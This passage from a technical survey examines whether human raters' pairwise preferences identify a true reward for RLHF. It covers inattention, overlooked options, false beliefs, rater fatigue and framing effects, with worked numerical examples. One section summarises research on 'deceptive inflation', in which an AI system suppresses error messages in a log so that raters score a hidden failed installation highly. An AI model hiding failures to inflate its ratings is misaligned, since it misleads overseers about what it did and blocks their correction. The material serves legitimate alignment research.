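A rater can choose quickly and consistently and still choose against their own values. Someone who thinks that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president will immediately pick the answer that names him, and will do so again if asked again, even if they care about accuracy above all. Someone who skips the names may pick it because it is short. Repeated answers, prices and response times measure how strongly a rater prefers an answer as they perceive it, so none of them corrects for a missed difference or a false belief.

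### Attention that differs between comparisons

Xing writes the log odds of choosing one answer over another as

log odds = η + a·Δ.

Here Δ is the reward difference the rater would find after careful thought, and a ≥ 0 is the attention the rater gives the comparison. The default η is a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to Δ, such as its familiar format or its first position on the screen. The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which a person gains from choosing well but loses κ for each unit of information used. In the simplest case, the best strategy gives log odds of this form with a = 1/κ. Xing treats this derivation as motivation rather than proof, because it describes choices in one particular state of the evidence, while the formula is meant to describe the overall share of votes.

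If A wins 52 per cent of choices against B, the log odds are 0.08. At least three accounts fit.

| Default towards A | Attention | A's reward minus B's | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | The answers are almost equally good |
| 0 | 0.04 | 2 | A is much better, but the difference is hard to see |
| 0.48 | 0.2 | −2 | B is much better, but A looks more familiar |

Choices alone place no limit on the rewards. For any rewards and any levels of attention, the formula reproduces every win probability exactly if the default for each pair is the observed log odds minus a·Δ. If we rule out defaults, the majority's choice in each pair must be the better answer (unless the pair gets no attention), but the choices don't determine how much better it is. Any rewards that rank each pair as the majority does will fit, with attention equal to the log odds divided by the reward difference.

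Low attention also makes votes less informative. Suppose there is no default, the true difference is 2, and the developer knows the level of attention. Xing's lower bound implies that finding the better answer with 95 per cent reliability takes at least about 80 votes when attention is 0.1, and at least about 8,100 when it is 0.01.

### A test for a single reward

If precision differs only between raters, each rater's own ranking stays intact, but if attention differs between pairs, even identical raters can produce choices that no reward fits. A single reward fits only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of answers. To show the converse, we can pick a reference answer and define the reward of every other answer as the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons from the reference to that answer. If all cycles sum to zero, every chain to the same answer gives the same total,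 so the reward is well defined and fits the choices. Unlike the version that checks three answers at a time, this test doesn't require raters to have compared every pair.

Equal attention everywhere passes the test because it only multiplies all rewards by the same number, but unequal attention generally fails. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. We can imagine that B and C are short texts that differ in one visible number, while A is a long essay that is tiring to compare with either.

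| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. Around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero, so no single reward fits all three comparisons. If raters compare all pairs equally often, A's win shares add up to 1.20 and B's to 1.28, so the usual fit, which follows total wins, puts B first. The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model predicts that A beats B only 47 per cent of the time. The earlier example with answers D, E and F had the same kind of reversal, but its raters disagreed with one another, whereas the raters here could all have the same rewards.

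The test misses some defaults. If raters are drawn to confident writing, and each answer has a fixed amount of confidence, the default for each pair is the difference between the two answers' confidence, so the defaults cancel around every cycle. A single reward then fits perfectly, but it is the true reward plus a bonus for confidence.

Xing applied the test to 57,477 votes between pairs of language models on Arena. Xing dropped ties and kept the largest connected group of pairs with at least 100 decisive votes each, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split the log odds into a part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2 per cent of the total, measured by squared size. Chance also produces cycles, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The simulated share averaged 2.5 per cent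 and was at least as high as the observed share in 0.8 per cent of runs (p = 0.008).

The result is good evidence that no single score explains these votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and about 0.0013 bits remain after a rough correction for sampling noise. The result also depends somewhat on how ties are counted. Counting a tie as half a win for each model raises the p-value to 0.06.

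It is weaker evidence about attention because, as Xing acknowledges, the votes combine many prompts and many people, which can produce cycles even when everyone reads carefully. In the earlier 70/30 population with opposite rankings of A, B and C, the log odds around the cycle sum to −0.34 although nobody overlooks anything. A model may also be better at code than at poetry, and the mix of prompts can differ from pair to pair. The platform chose which models to pair, and the analysis takes that choice as given. Separating these explanations would require repeated votes on fixed prompts, ideally with a measure of how closely each voter read.

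### Options that the rater never considered

A rater may also ignore an answer, for instance by choosing the first one without opening the second. Economists call the options that a person actually compares the consideration set. Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that choices reveal preferences at one extreme, where everyone considers every option, and reveal nothing about them at the other, where the make-up of the set alone determines what a person picks. In 1977, Charles Manski proposed a general model of unobserved choice sets, along with a special case in which the sets are independent of preferences. This independence is doubtful for raters, since people who care about accuracy are probably more likely to read to the end.

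An overlooked option looks the same as a disliked one. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove a strong version of this for choices among priced goods. As long as the set of options each person considers doesn't change with prices or income, any account in which people overlook some options has an equivalent in which everyone considers everything. They construct the equivalent by giving each overlooked option a lower utility than every considered one.

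*What do consumers consider before they choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses asymmetric responses to separate the two. For example, suppose raters always read the first answer but read the second only with probability m, which rises when the first has visible typos. Raters who read only the first answer choose it. The second answer's share of choices is then m·σ(d), where d is its reward minus that of the first. If the answers are equally good and m is 0.5, this share is 25 per cent.

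Suppose each unit of typos lowers an answer's reward by 1, and each unit in the first answer also raises m by 0.2. For small changes, typos in the first answer raise the second's share at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225 per unit, while typos in the second answer lower its share at a rate of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If everyone read both answers, only the reward difference would matter and the two rates would be equal. Here they differ by 0.1. Dividing this difference by the second answer's share, 0.25, gives 0.4, the proportional rate at which m rises (0.2/0.5). Repeating this at different levels of typos gives m up to a constant factor. Determining that factor takes a further assumption, such as that everyone reads on if the first answer is bad enough.

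The method requires typos to matter equally in both answers. Bhattacharya and Martin give a counterexample in which everyone considers all three options, but the money left over is worth more to people when they choose the first option. Raising the first option's price then moves more people to the second than an equal rise in the second's price moves to the first. An analyst who trusted the symmetry rule would wrongly infer inattention. The analyst could also miss real inattention. If m stayed at 0.5 regardless of typos, both rates in the example would be 0.125, and the data would look symmetric although half the raters never read the second answer.

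*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. Suppose there are five answers and each rater considers at least four. A rater then overlooks at most one, so the answer they choose is their best or second best. If 30 per cent choose A, at least 30 per cent of raters have A among their top two. Similar inequalities hold for every group of answers, however taste and attention are related. Combined with restrictions on preferences, these inequalities narrow down the distribution of tastes, but they usually leave a range of possible distributions. If there are only two answers, a minimum of one gives no restriction, and a minimum of two simply assumes that no rater overlooks either answer.

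Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021) obtain more precise results for choices under risk by making stronger assumptions. They assume that a person's taste is a single number and that, as it rises, the preference between any two options switches at most once. Anyone who picks an option that isn't the best at any value of that number must then have overlooked something. This restriction suits attitudes to risk better than judgements of text, where people's tastes for length, tone and detail can differ independently.

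Bhattacharya and Martin point out that extreme incentives can also reveal how many people consider an option. If a large enough subsidy makes one option better than every rival for almost everyone, the share who choose it approaches the share who consider it. A developer could print a bonus at the end of the second answer for anyone who chooses that answer. If 20 per cent still choose the first answer however large the bonus is, about 20 per cent don't read that far. The estimate would apply only to raters who didn't expect a bonus, because those who did would look for it.

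The main result is more encouraging. If consideration sets are stable, demand at different prices and incomes identifies how much money would compensate each share of the population for a price change, even when no one knows which options people considered. This works because a price change affects people only through the options they consider. The result doesn't show what raters would choose if they looked at the options they now ignore, which is what a developer who wants the reward under full attention needs to know.

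### Beliefs and values in the same choice

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, makes a related argument about beliefs. Economists usually assume that people choosing under uncertainty maximise expected utility, but many pairs of beliefs and utilities imply the same choice. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Many proposers offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence of a preference for fairness.

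Suppose the sum is $10. A selfish proposer might believe that the chance of acceptance is c/(10 − c) for an offer of c dollars, reaching certainty at $5. The expected gain is then (10 − c) × c/(10 − c) = c, which is highest at $5, and offering more would only cost money. So this proposer offers half without caring about fairness. A proposer with the same belief who wants the product of the two payoffs to be large also offers half. Manski combines these two kinds of utility with three kinds of belief, and four of the six resulting types offer an even split.

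The question about South Africa's president has the same structure. Suppose two raters value the brevity of the Zuma answer at 1, and a correct answer is worth c more to them than a wrong one. If a rater believes Zuma is in office with probability q, the expected reward difference in favor of the Zuma answer is 1 + c(2q − 1).

| Rater | Value of correctness, c | Believed chance, q | Difference now | Difference once informed |
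|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 45% | 0.5 | −4 |
| Second | 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |

If both raters choose with equal precision, each picks the Zuma answer 62 per cent of the time, and repeating the choice would never reveal which of them cares more about correctness. An analyst who assumed that both know the facts would solve 1 − c = 0.5 and conclude that correctness is worth 0.5 to each of them, a tenth of its true value to the first rater.

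Economists commonly assume that people know the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. Manski finds it implausible because people forming expectations face the same problems of inference as the researchers who study them. He shows that it can also mislead researchers about what people value. If young people ignore their own ability when they predict the returns to schooling, a researcher who assumes they account for it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the returns.

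### Raters who see part of the work

Raters are likely to form false beliefs when they can't see much of an AI system's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) assumes that a rater forms beliefs about what happened from what is visible and then compares expected rewards. In the paper's example, a system tries to install software, and the rater reads only a log. The system can add a command that suppresses error messages.

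Let a visible error have a reward of 0, a skipped installation 5, and a hidden error −1. The log shows no error in the last two cases. A rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an error was hidden, and so values it at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. Hiding an error therefore raises the system's score from 0 to 4.4 but lowers the true reward from 0 to −1. This happens even if the rater's estimate of 10 per cent is exactly right when the data are collected, because the reward model gives every hidden error a score of 4.4. Training then makes hiding more common, so the estimate becomes too low.

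Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy's score rises while raters overestimate it more. They also define overjustification, in which the policy gives up true reward to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, a system might print a long log of a successful installation for a rater who would rather not read it. They prove that if the events fully determine what the rater sees, a policy that raters judge best but that isn't truly best must do at least one of the two, compared with a truly best policy that raters don't judge best.

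Knowing the rater's beliefs doesn't always solve the problem. In the example, choices reveal only that

0.9·r(skipped) + 0.1·r(hidden) = 4.4.

Rewards of 5 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 4 and 8, and then a hidden error would be the better of the two. Lang and colleagues express the general condition in matrix terms. Beliefs turn a list of true rewards into a list of judged rewards, so a change to the true rewards is undetectable if it leaves every judged reward the same. The choices identify the true rewards, up to a constant, only if no such change is possible.

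A second belief would remove the ambiguity. If some raters learn that half of all silent logs hide an error, they value a silent log at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the two equations together give 5 for a skipped installation and −1 for a hidden error. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward, but how small depends on how much the beliefs vary. If the developer takes the second belief to be 51 per cent instead of 50, the inferred gap between a skipped installation and a hidden error is 5.9 instead of 6. If the second belief is 12 per cent and the developer takes it to be 13, the inferred gap is 4.

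In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three. In the fourth case, the rater's choices left the reward ambiguous. They also left it ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. The rater was simulated and its beliefs were known exactly, so the experiment shows that the correction works when the beliefs are available, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain them.

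Real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features that the rater thinks are present. In an early experiment, raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows this can treat the approval as evidence about grasping, not hovering. The reward is fully determined if the rater's beliefs across all observations vary in enough directions to cover every combination of features that can occur.

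Nobody has a list of the features raters use, so Lang and Forré also allow a substitute model whose features can be translated linearly into the rater's. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they don't test this. Full access to the work would not remove the problem, because a rater can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), it is the learning system that has to infer the hidden state.

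### Values and errors of reasoning

If we know nothing about how a rater goes wrong, we can't identify the reward from the rater's choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behavior, and show that any reward fits any behavior if the planner can be anything. A rater who always picks the longer answer may like length and choose well, hate length and always choose the option they like less, or have no preference and follow a habit. Observing the rater in more situations doesn't help, because each of these explanations can be extended to cover them.

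Choosing the simplest account of a person's behavior may not identify their true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a program for the behavior, describing a person who has no preferences and just behaves that way takes only a few more symbols. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds very little. The account we would find reasonable must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, it must specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer than the others.

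Critics reply that this last step isn't proved. Human behavior comes from minds that have goals and make errors, so a description of those goals and errors might be the shortest way to generate the behavior. The description's complexity doesn't show that a shorter one exists. They add that the same argument would count against physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't solve the problem of reversed signs. An account in which the rater wants the opposite and always fails is about as simple as the reasonable one, however long they are. We could use either account to predict the rater's next choice, but a policy trained on the reversed reward would aim for what the rater most dislikes.

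The argument also applies only when every possible planner is allowed. Reward differences could be identified in the earlier sections because the Bradley-Terry formula with positive precision allows only one kind of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, and accept that people make them all the time and often agree on them. Even the weak assumption that people who have checked a sum prefer the correct total to a wrong one is enough to rule out the reversed signs. Asking raters which of their choices were mistakes also helps only with an assumption about how to interpret their replies, which are themselves behavior.

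Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, reach a similar conclusion in economics and criticise researchers for claiming to know which restrictions on choice would make people better off. They cite a result showing how much can remain unknown. Suppose that answer A would satisfy 60 per cent of readers and answer B 50 per cent. If readers choose for themselves, the share satisfied could be anything from 10 to 100 per cent, depending on how many would be satisfied by both answers and how well people choose.

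### Designs that separate the explanations

The most direct remedy for a false belief is to show the missing evidence to a random subset of raters. In the two-rater example, an official page naming the current president would lower the Zuma answer's share from 62 per cent to 2 per cent if raters are like the first, and to 50 per cent if they are like the second. Random assignment makes the two groups' tastes equal on average, so the change must come from the page. In the software example, raters who see the complete log judge skipped installations and hidden errors separately, and the developer no longer needs to know their beliefs. Lang and colleagues mention the related idea of combining a few expensive evaluations of the full record with many cheap ones of the visible part.

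The informed group's votes still average over different tastes, so they have all the difficulties of anonymous comparisons. The design also requires raters to read and believe the evidence, and not to treat it as a hint about which answer the developer wants. The design can't be used for work that nobody can check.

An experiment on attention requires less knowledge of the facts. Suppose a random half of raters get more time and a bonus for careful reading. In Xing's model, their log odds are η + a₁Δ, and those of the other raters are η + a₀Δ. The difference is (a₁ − a₀)Δ, so if attention rises, the sign of this difference shows which answer is better. For example, if A's log odds fall from 0.2 to −0.4, B is better, and the original majority for A came from a default. If attention rises by the same amount on two pairs, the ratio of the changes in log odds equals the ratio of the pairs' reward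 differences.

The subtraction works only if the default stays the same. In the theory behind the formula, the default depends on how hard it is to get information, so a treatment that makes reading easier may also change the default. Highlighting carries a similar risk, because drawing the eye to one answer could create the preference that the treatment is supposed to measure. In the perceptual task that Xing reanalysed, an extra second spent looking at one option went with log odds 0.91 higher for that option, about as much as a full step in the true difference. This isn't proof of an effect, since people may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose.

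Manski proposes asking people for their beliefs as probabilities. If raters who share the first rater's values report different chances that Zuma is in office, a developer can work out from their choices how much they value correctness. The log odds of their choices are 0.5 at a chance of 45 per cent and −1.5 at 25 per cent. The log odds fall by 2 while the term 2q − 1 falls by 0.4, so c is 2/0.4, or 5. This comparison assumes that informed and uninformed raters have the same values. Changing beliefs at random would guarantee that, but a survey doesn't. Asking about the president also alerts raters to the names, so a developer should ask after raters have made their choice. Manski accepts that some people may not have precise probabilities in mind and suggests letting them report a range.

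*Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) applies a similar method to willingness to pay. Respondents state how likely they would be to choose each option in hypothetical scenarios. Two scenarios at most are enough to identify the distribution of willingness to pay, even though respondents are uncertain about what they will learn before the real choice. This method could mean fewer questions for each rater, but stated probabilities may be less reliable for unfamiliar texts than for jobs or wages.

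Items with known answers can calibrate the attention formula. Suppose raters' log odds are 1.1 on pairs with a true difference of 2 and 0.3 on pairs with no difference. The default is then 0.3 and attention is 0.4, so a new pair with log odds of −0.5 has a true difference of −2. But an answer key shows only which answer is correct, not how much better it is, so the developer must get the size of the difference elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the new pair receives the same attention as the test pairs. Developers can plant only the kinds of error they know about, and raters may miss other kinds more often.

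## Rater states that change during the work

Ann's fatigue is a passing state, and Bob's lasting preference for short answers is a type. Both make a rater's successive choices resemble each other. Making a choice can have the same effect if it changes the rater, for instance by making them want to seem consistent. A developer who wants to correct for fatigue has to distinguish it from these other two causes.

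### Lasting types and the effect of answering

Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) studies this problem in employment. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, either because they differ from others in lasting ways or because working changed them. Heckman calls the second effect true state dependence, where "state" means the previous outcome, not a condition such as fatigue.

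| Urns at the start | After each draw | Corresponding raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix for everyone | The ball goes back | Identical and unchanging |
| A different mix for each person | The ball goes back | Lasting types |
| Same mix for everyone | A red draw adds red balls | Changed by their own answers |
| Same mix for everyone | Random balls replace some of the old ones, whatever the draw | In passing states |

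With one draw per person, all four schemes can produce the same share of red, so separating them requires each person's history. In the 70/30 population, 72 per cent of raters who choose A the first time choose A the second time, compared with 30 per cent of those who first choose B. An analyst who pooled the histories and ignored the two types would conclude that choosing A raises the chance of choosing it again by 43 percentage points, although answering does not change any rater. Heckman's remedy is to give each person their own intercept. In Heckman's data on married women, analyses that did not properly account for lasting differences between the women greatly overstated the effect of past work. The unmeasured differences also faded over time, as in the fourth urn.

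The earlier test, which checks whether AAB and ABA are equally common, can sometimes reveal true state dependence. Suppose the third urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each red draw adds one red ball. The probability is then 8.3 per cent for red-red-black, 11.1 per cent for red-black-red and 16.7 per cent for black-red-red. But if each black draw also adds a black ball, all three sequences have a probability of 8.3 per cent. A population of types whose win probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the same probabilities as this version of the urn for histories of any length.

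Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, proves a more general limit. Each person has two potential outcomes in every period, one for each possible previous outcome, and we observe only one. Without further assumptions, the histories are consistent both with past outcomes having no effect and with past outcomes causing all the observed persistence. Assuming a form of stability over time, Torgovitsky attributes at least 30 to 40 per cent of the four-month persistence in unemployment among high-school-educated American men to state dependence.

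A developer has an advantage over a labor economist because the developer controls what comes before each comparison. Half the raters, chosen at random, could first judge a pair in which nearly everyone picks the longer answer, and the other half a pair in which nearly everyone picks the shorter one. Any difference between the groups on the next pair comes from the earlier one. Reading the earlier pair may affect raters as much as choosing between its answers. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. A third group that reads the earlier pair without choosing would help separate the effect of reading from the effect of choosing.

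### A shift that more labels don't remove

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model a passing state as a shift in the win probability. Let p₀ be the probability that unaffected raters prefer a given answer, and suppose that for a fraction f of the labels the rater's state raises this probability by d. The observed win probability is

(1 − f)·p₀ + f·(p₀ + d) = p₀ + f·d.

More labels make the estimate of p₀ + f·d more precise but don't bring it closer to p₀. In one illustration, f is 0.2 and d is 0.15, so the shift is 0.03. This shift raises the fitted reward difference from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, if the starting split is even, and adds 0.39 if it starts at 90 per cent. Policy training can then enlarge the effect. A reward difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favored answer by 1.13 if γ, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 1, and by 3.3 if γ is 0.1.

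Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing prompts may also shift together. This correlation leaves f·d unchanged but makes the sample less informative. If raters work in teams of n, give one label each and have a correlation of ρ within a team, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand raters in five teams of 200 give about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a win probability near one half is then 7.2 percentage points instead of 1.6, so an audit could easily miss a shift of 3 points. Hiring more people into the same five teams hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.1, or 50.

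All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit plan, not evidence that raters' states have shifted any model's training data, and they note that nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF raters. They predict that long exposure to distressing material makes raters favor answers that give immediate and unconditional validation. The hypothesis would be weakened if labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Testing the effect of exposure requires raters' individual work histories, which outsiders can't get. The proposed pilot study instead compares three training stages of one public model. It could validate their measures of emotional language, but it can't show that raters' states caused any difference.

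### Measured drift

Most direct measurements come from people who label or score single items. In CIFAR-10H, an image collection, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 pictures in a row, with an average accuracy of 94.9 per cent. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks accuracy through these sessions. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures, and then their accuracy fell sharply. The researchers selected this worker and two others because their accuracy drifted, so these cases don't show how common drift is.

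In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. Passing states may explain this gap, but the students spread their work out most in the later batches, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of delay from other changes during the project. People who are tired in the same way may also agree on the wrong label, so high agreement doesn't prove quality.

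Repeating items in random order, without telling the raters, gives cleaner evidence. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which passages from research papers they found annoying. On 80 repeated passages, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator marked 5.6 per cent of passages from recent papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0 per cent in the next, which was labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so the rise doesn't look like fatigue within a session. The first annotator's rate levelled off after the first fifth of the work, perhaps because the annotator took that long to settle on a standard.

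The study closest to RLHF is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9 per cent of cases if they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 per cent if they had called it slightly better. Ordinary noise could explain both figures. If we ignore ties, a rater whose state never changes and who has a 71 per cent chance of choosing one of the answers would repeat the choice 59 per cent of the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when annotators rated the similarity of two responses again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Drift is therefore real in some annotators and small in others, and none of these studies estimates f or d for preference data.

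### Hidden states in consecutive answers

A developer who keeps each rater's choices in order can sometimes recover temporary states such as fatigue without measuring them. A hidden Markov model assumes that a rater's states follow a Markov chain and that each choice depends only on the state at that moment. Suppose Ann compares the same two answers repeatedly, is rested half the time, and has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same state from one comparison to the next. She picks the long answer 95 per cent of the time when rested and 27 per cent when tired.

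Let w be the share of time she is rested and D the difference between her two choice probabilities. Let h measure how persistent her state is, from 0 if each state is independent of the last to 1 if it never changes. Here h is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If we code the long answer as 1 and the short one as 0, the covariance is w(1 − w)D²h between neighbouring answers and w(1 − w)D²h² between answers two steps apart. The joint central moment of three consecutive answers is w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)D³h².

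For Ann the two covariances are 0.093 and 0.075, and their ratio gives h = 0.8. Dividing the first by h gives w(1 − w)D² = 0.117. The third moment is zero, so w is one half and D is 0.68. Since she picks the long answer 61 per cent of the time overall, her probabilities of picking it in the two states must be 95 and 27 per cent.

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013) prove the general result, in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, that three consecutive observations identify the model if the number of states is known, the matrix of transition probabilities has full rank, and the states' distributions of answers are linearly independent. Three are also necessary, according to *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015). With two states, full rank means h isn't zero, which rules out the earlier case in which Ann's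 state changed at random between answers.

When raters choose between two answers, the linear independence condition limits the theorem to two states. Each state has a distribution of the form (p, 1 − p), and at most two of these can be linearly independent. The theorem therefore covers raters who are either rested or tired, but not raters who may also be bored, unless the developer records more at each step, such as a response time. Using longer runs of answers also allows more states, as in the earlier result of Allman and colleagues.

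Comparing answers that are further apart also helps to distinguish passing states from lasting types. In Ann's case, the covariance shrinks to 0.013 for answers ten steps apart, whereas lasting types would keep it constant. If the covariance levels off above zero, the remainder measures differences between types. But a fading covariance doesn't prove that a passing state exists. A rater who sometimes copies the previous answer and otherwise chooses afresh produces the same data as a rater with two hidden states who always chooses the long answer in one state and the short answer in the other.

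Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, allow past choices to affect the hidden state. One of their examples adds the health of Harold Zurcher, a bus depot manager, to John Rust's model of how Zurcher decided when to replace engines. In the published version, they need five consecutive observations, or four if the process doesn't change over time. The previous hidden state may affect the current observation only through the current hidden state and the previous observation. The observations must also be rich enough, so the conditions fail if the hidden state is continuous, like a degree of fatigue, and everything observed is discrete, like a choice between two answers.

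These theorems don't determine which state is which. Gassiat and colleagues identify the states only up to a swap of labels, and Hu and Shum need a convention, such as ordering the states by the average observation that follows. From Ann's choices, a developer can learn that she picks the long answer 95 per cent of the time in one state and 27 per cent in the other, but not which state is the rested one. To tell the states apart, the developer might assume that raters start each shift rested, but they may also start out of practice, like the annotator who took a fifth of the work to settle.

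The true reward can't be identified if nobody in the data is ever rested, so that f equals 1. Suppose Ann and Bob are always tired. Their reward differences are then −1 and −5, and together they pick the long answer 14 per cent of the time. Two rested raters with a lasting dislike of long answers would produce the same choices in the same order, so nobody could tell from the data that Ann prefers the long answer when rested. A test on held-out labels wouldn't help, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, because the raters who supplied those labels work under the same conditions.

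### Choices that survive a change of frame

A developer therefore needs answers from more than one condition to learn anything about a shifted state. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what such answers reveal when each person chooses only once. They use "frame" for what Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition, such as the order of two answers on the screen. Suppose each rater sees a long answer and a short one in random order, and the long answer wins 65 per cent of choices when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second.

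Goldin and Reck assume that a frame shifts everyone it affects in the same direction, here towards the first answer. The 40 per cent of raters who pick the long answer when it is second would therefore also pick it when it is first. Likewise, the 35 per cent who pick the short answer when it is second would also pick it when it is first. The remaining 25 per cent choose whichever answer comes first. Among the 75 per cent who choose consistently, the share who choose the long answer is 0.40/0.75, or 53 per cent. Each rater needs to answer only once, and the developer never learns which raters are consistent.

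The method also assumes that consistent choices reveal preferences. This assumption fails if a bias, such as permanent fatigue, affects both frames. Even when the assumption holds, the method gives a share of raters rather than an average reward, so the result has all the limits of a win probability.

The analyst can't tell from the choices what the other 25 per cent prefer. The share of all raters who prefer the long answer could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent, or from 5 to 100 per cent if some raters are drawn to the second answer instead. The analyst can assume that inconsistent raters have the same preferences as consistent ones, but this is doubtful if people with more at stake are better at resisting the frame.

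Goldin and Reck's data on an American pension plan show how much the assumption matters. Participation was 49.1 per cent when employees had to opt in and 85.9 per cent when they had to opt out. Among employees whose choice did not depend on the default, 77.7 per cent preferred to take part. If the other employees are assumed to have the same preferences as those of the same pay, age, sex and race in this group, the estimate for the whole workforce is 75.0 per cent. A model in which people accept the default when little is at stake gives 69.2 per cent.

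If fatigue is the frame, the consistent raters, who choose the same answer tired or rested, may not represent the whole group. Suppose Ann and Bob choose without noise. Bob always picks the short answer, while Ann picks the long answer when rested and the short one when tired. Bob is the only consistent rater, and he prefers the short answer, but the average of their rested rewards favors the long answer by 1.

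Goldin and Reck also use changes that make people less sensitive to a frame without altering their preferences. Suppose some raters, picked at random, get a break, and they choose the long answer 50 per cent of the time when it comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second. The share of raters who choose consistently is 95 per cent with the break, up from 75 per cent without it. Only 5 of the 20 added percentage points are raters who prefer the long answer, so the raters whom the break made consistent differ from the rest. The share of all raters who prefer the long answer can now be placed between 45 and 50 per cent, whereas a small majority of those who were consistent without the break preferred it.

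### Random order, random breaks and repeats

The simplest way to detect drift is to have each rater judge the pairs in a fresh random order. Early and late answers then concern the same pairs on average, so a change in the win probability during the session comes from the raters and not from the items. Random order also exposes every pair to the same mix of states. This doesn't remove the shift those states cause, and it protects comparisons between pairs only if the state affects them equally. For example, fatigue that favors short answers will still distort the results more for pairs whose answers differ in length.

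The order on the screen needs to be randomised separately, and so does the order of questions if there are several. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators found offensive language in 40.0 per cent of tweets when they answered two questions on one screen, and in 33.8 per cent under one ordering of the questions.

Raters also gain practice as they work, so a change during the session doesn't show that they are tired. Random breaks test this more directly. If f₁ is the share of affected labels without a break and f₂ the share after one, the break changes the win probability by (f₁ − f₂)·d. Suppose an answer wins 53 per cent of choices without a break and 51 per cent after one. If the break restores everyone, p₀ is 51 per cent. If it only halves the share affected, p₀ is 49 per cent and most unaffected raters prefer the other answer. Breaks of different lengths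 would show whether the effect levels off, though strain built up over months could remain after all of them. Deliberately stressing raters would create a larger contrast, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that such studies require ethical review.

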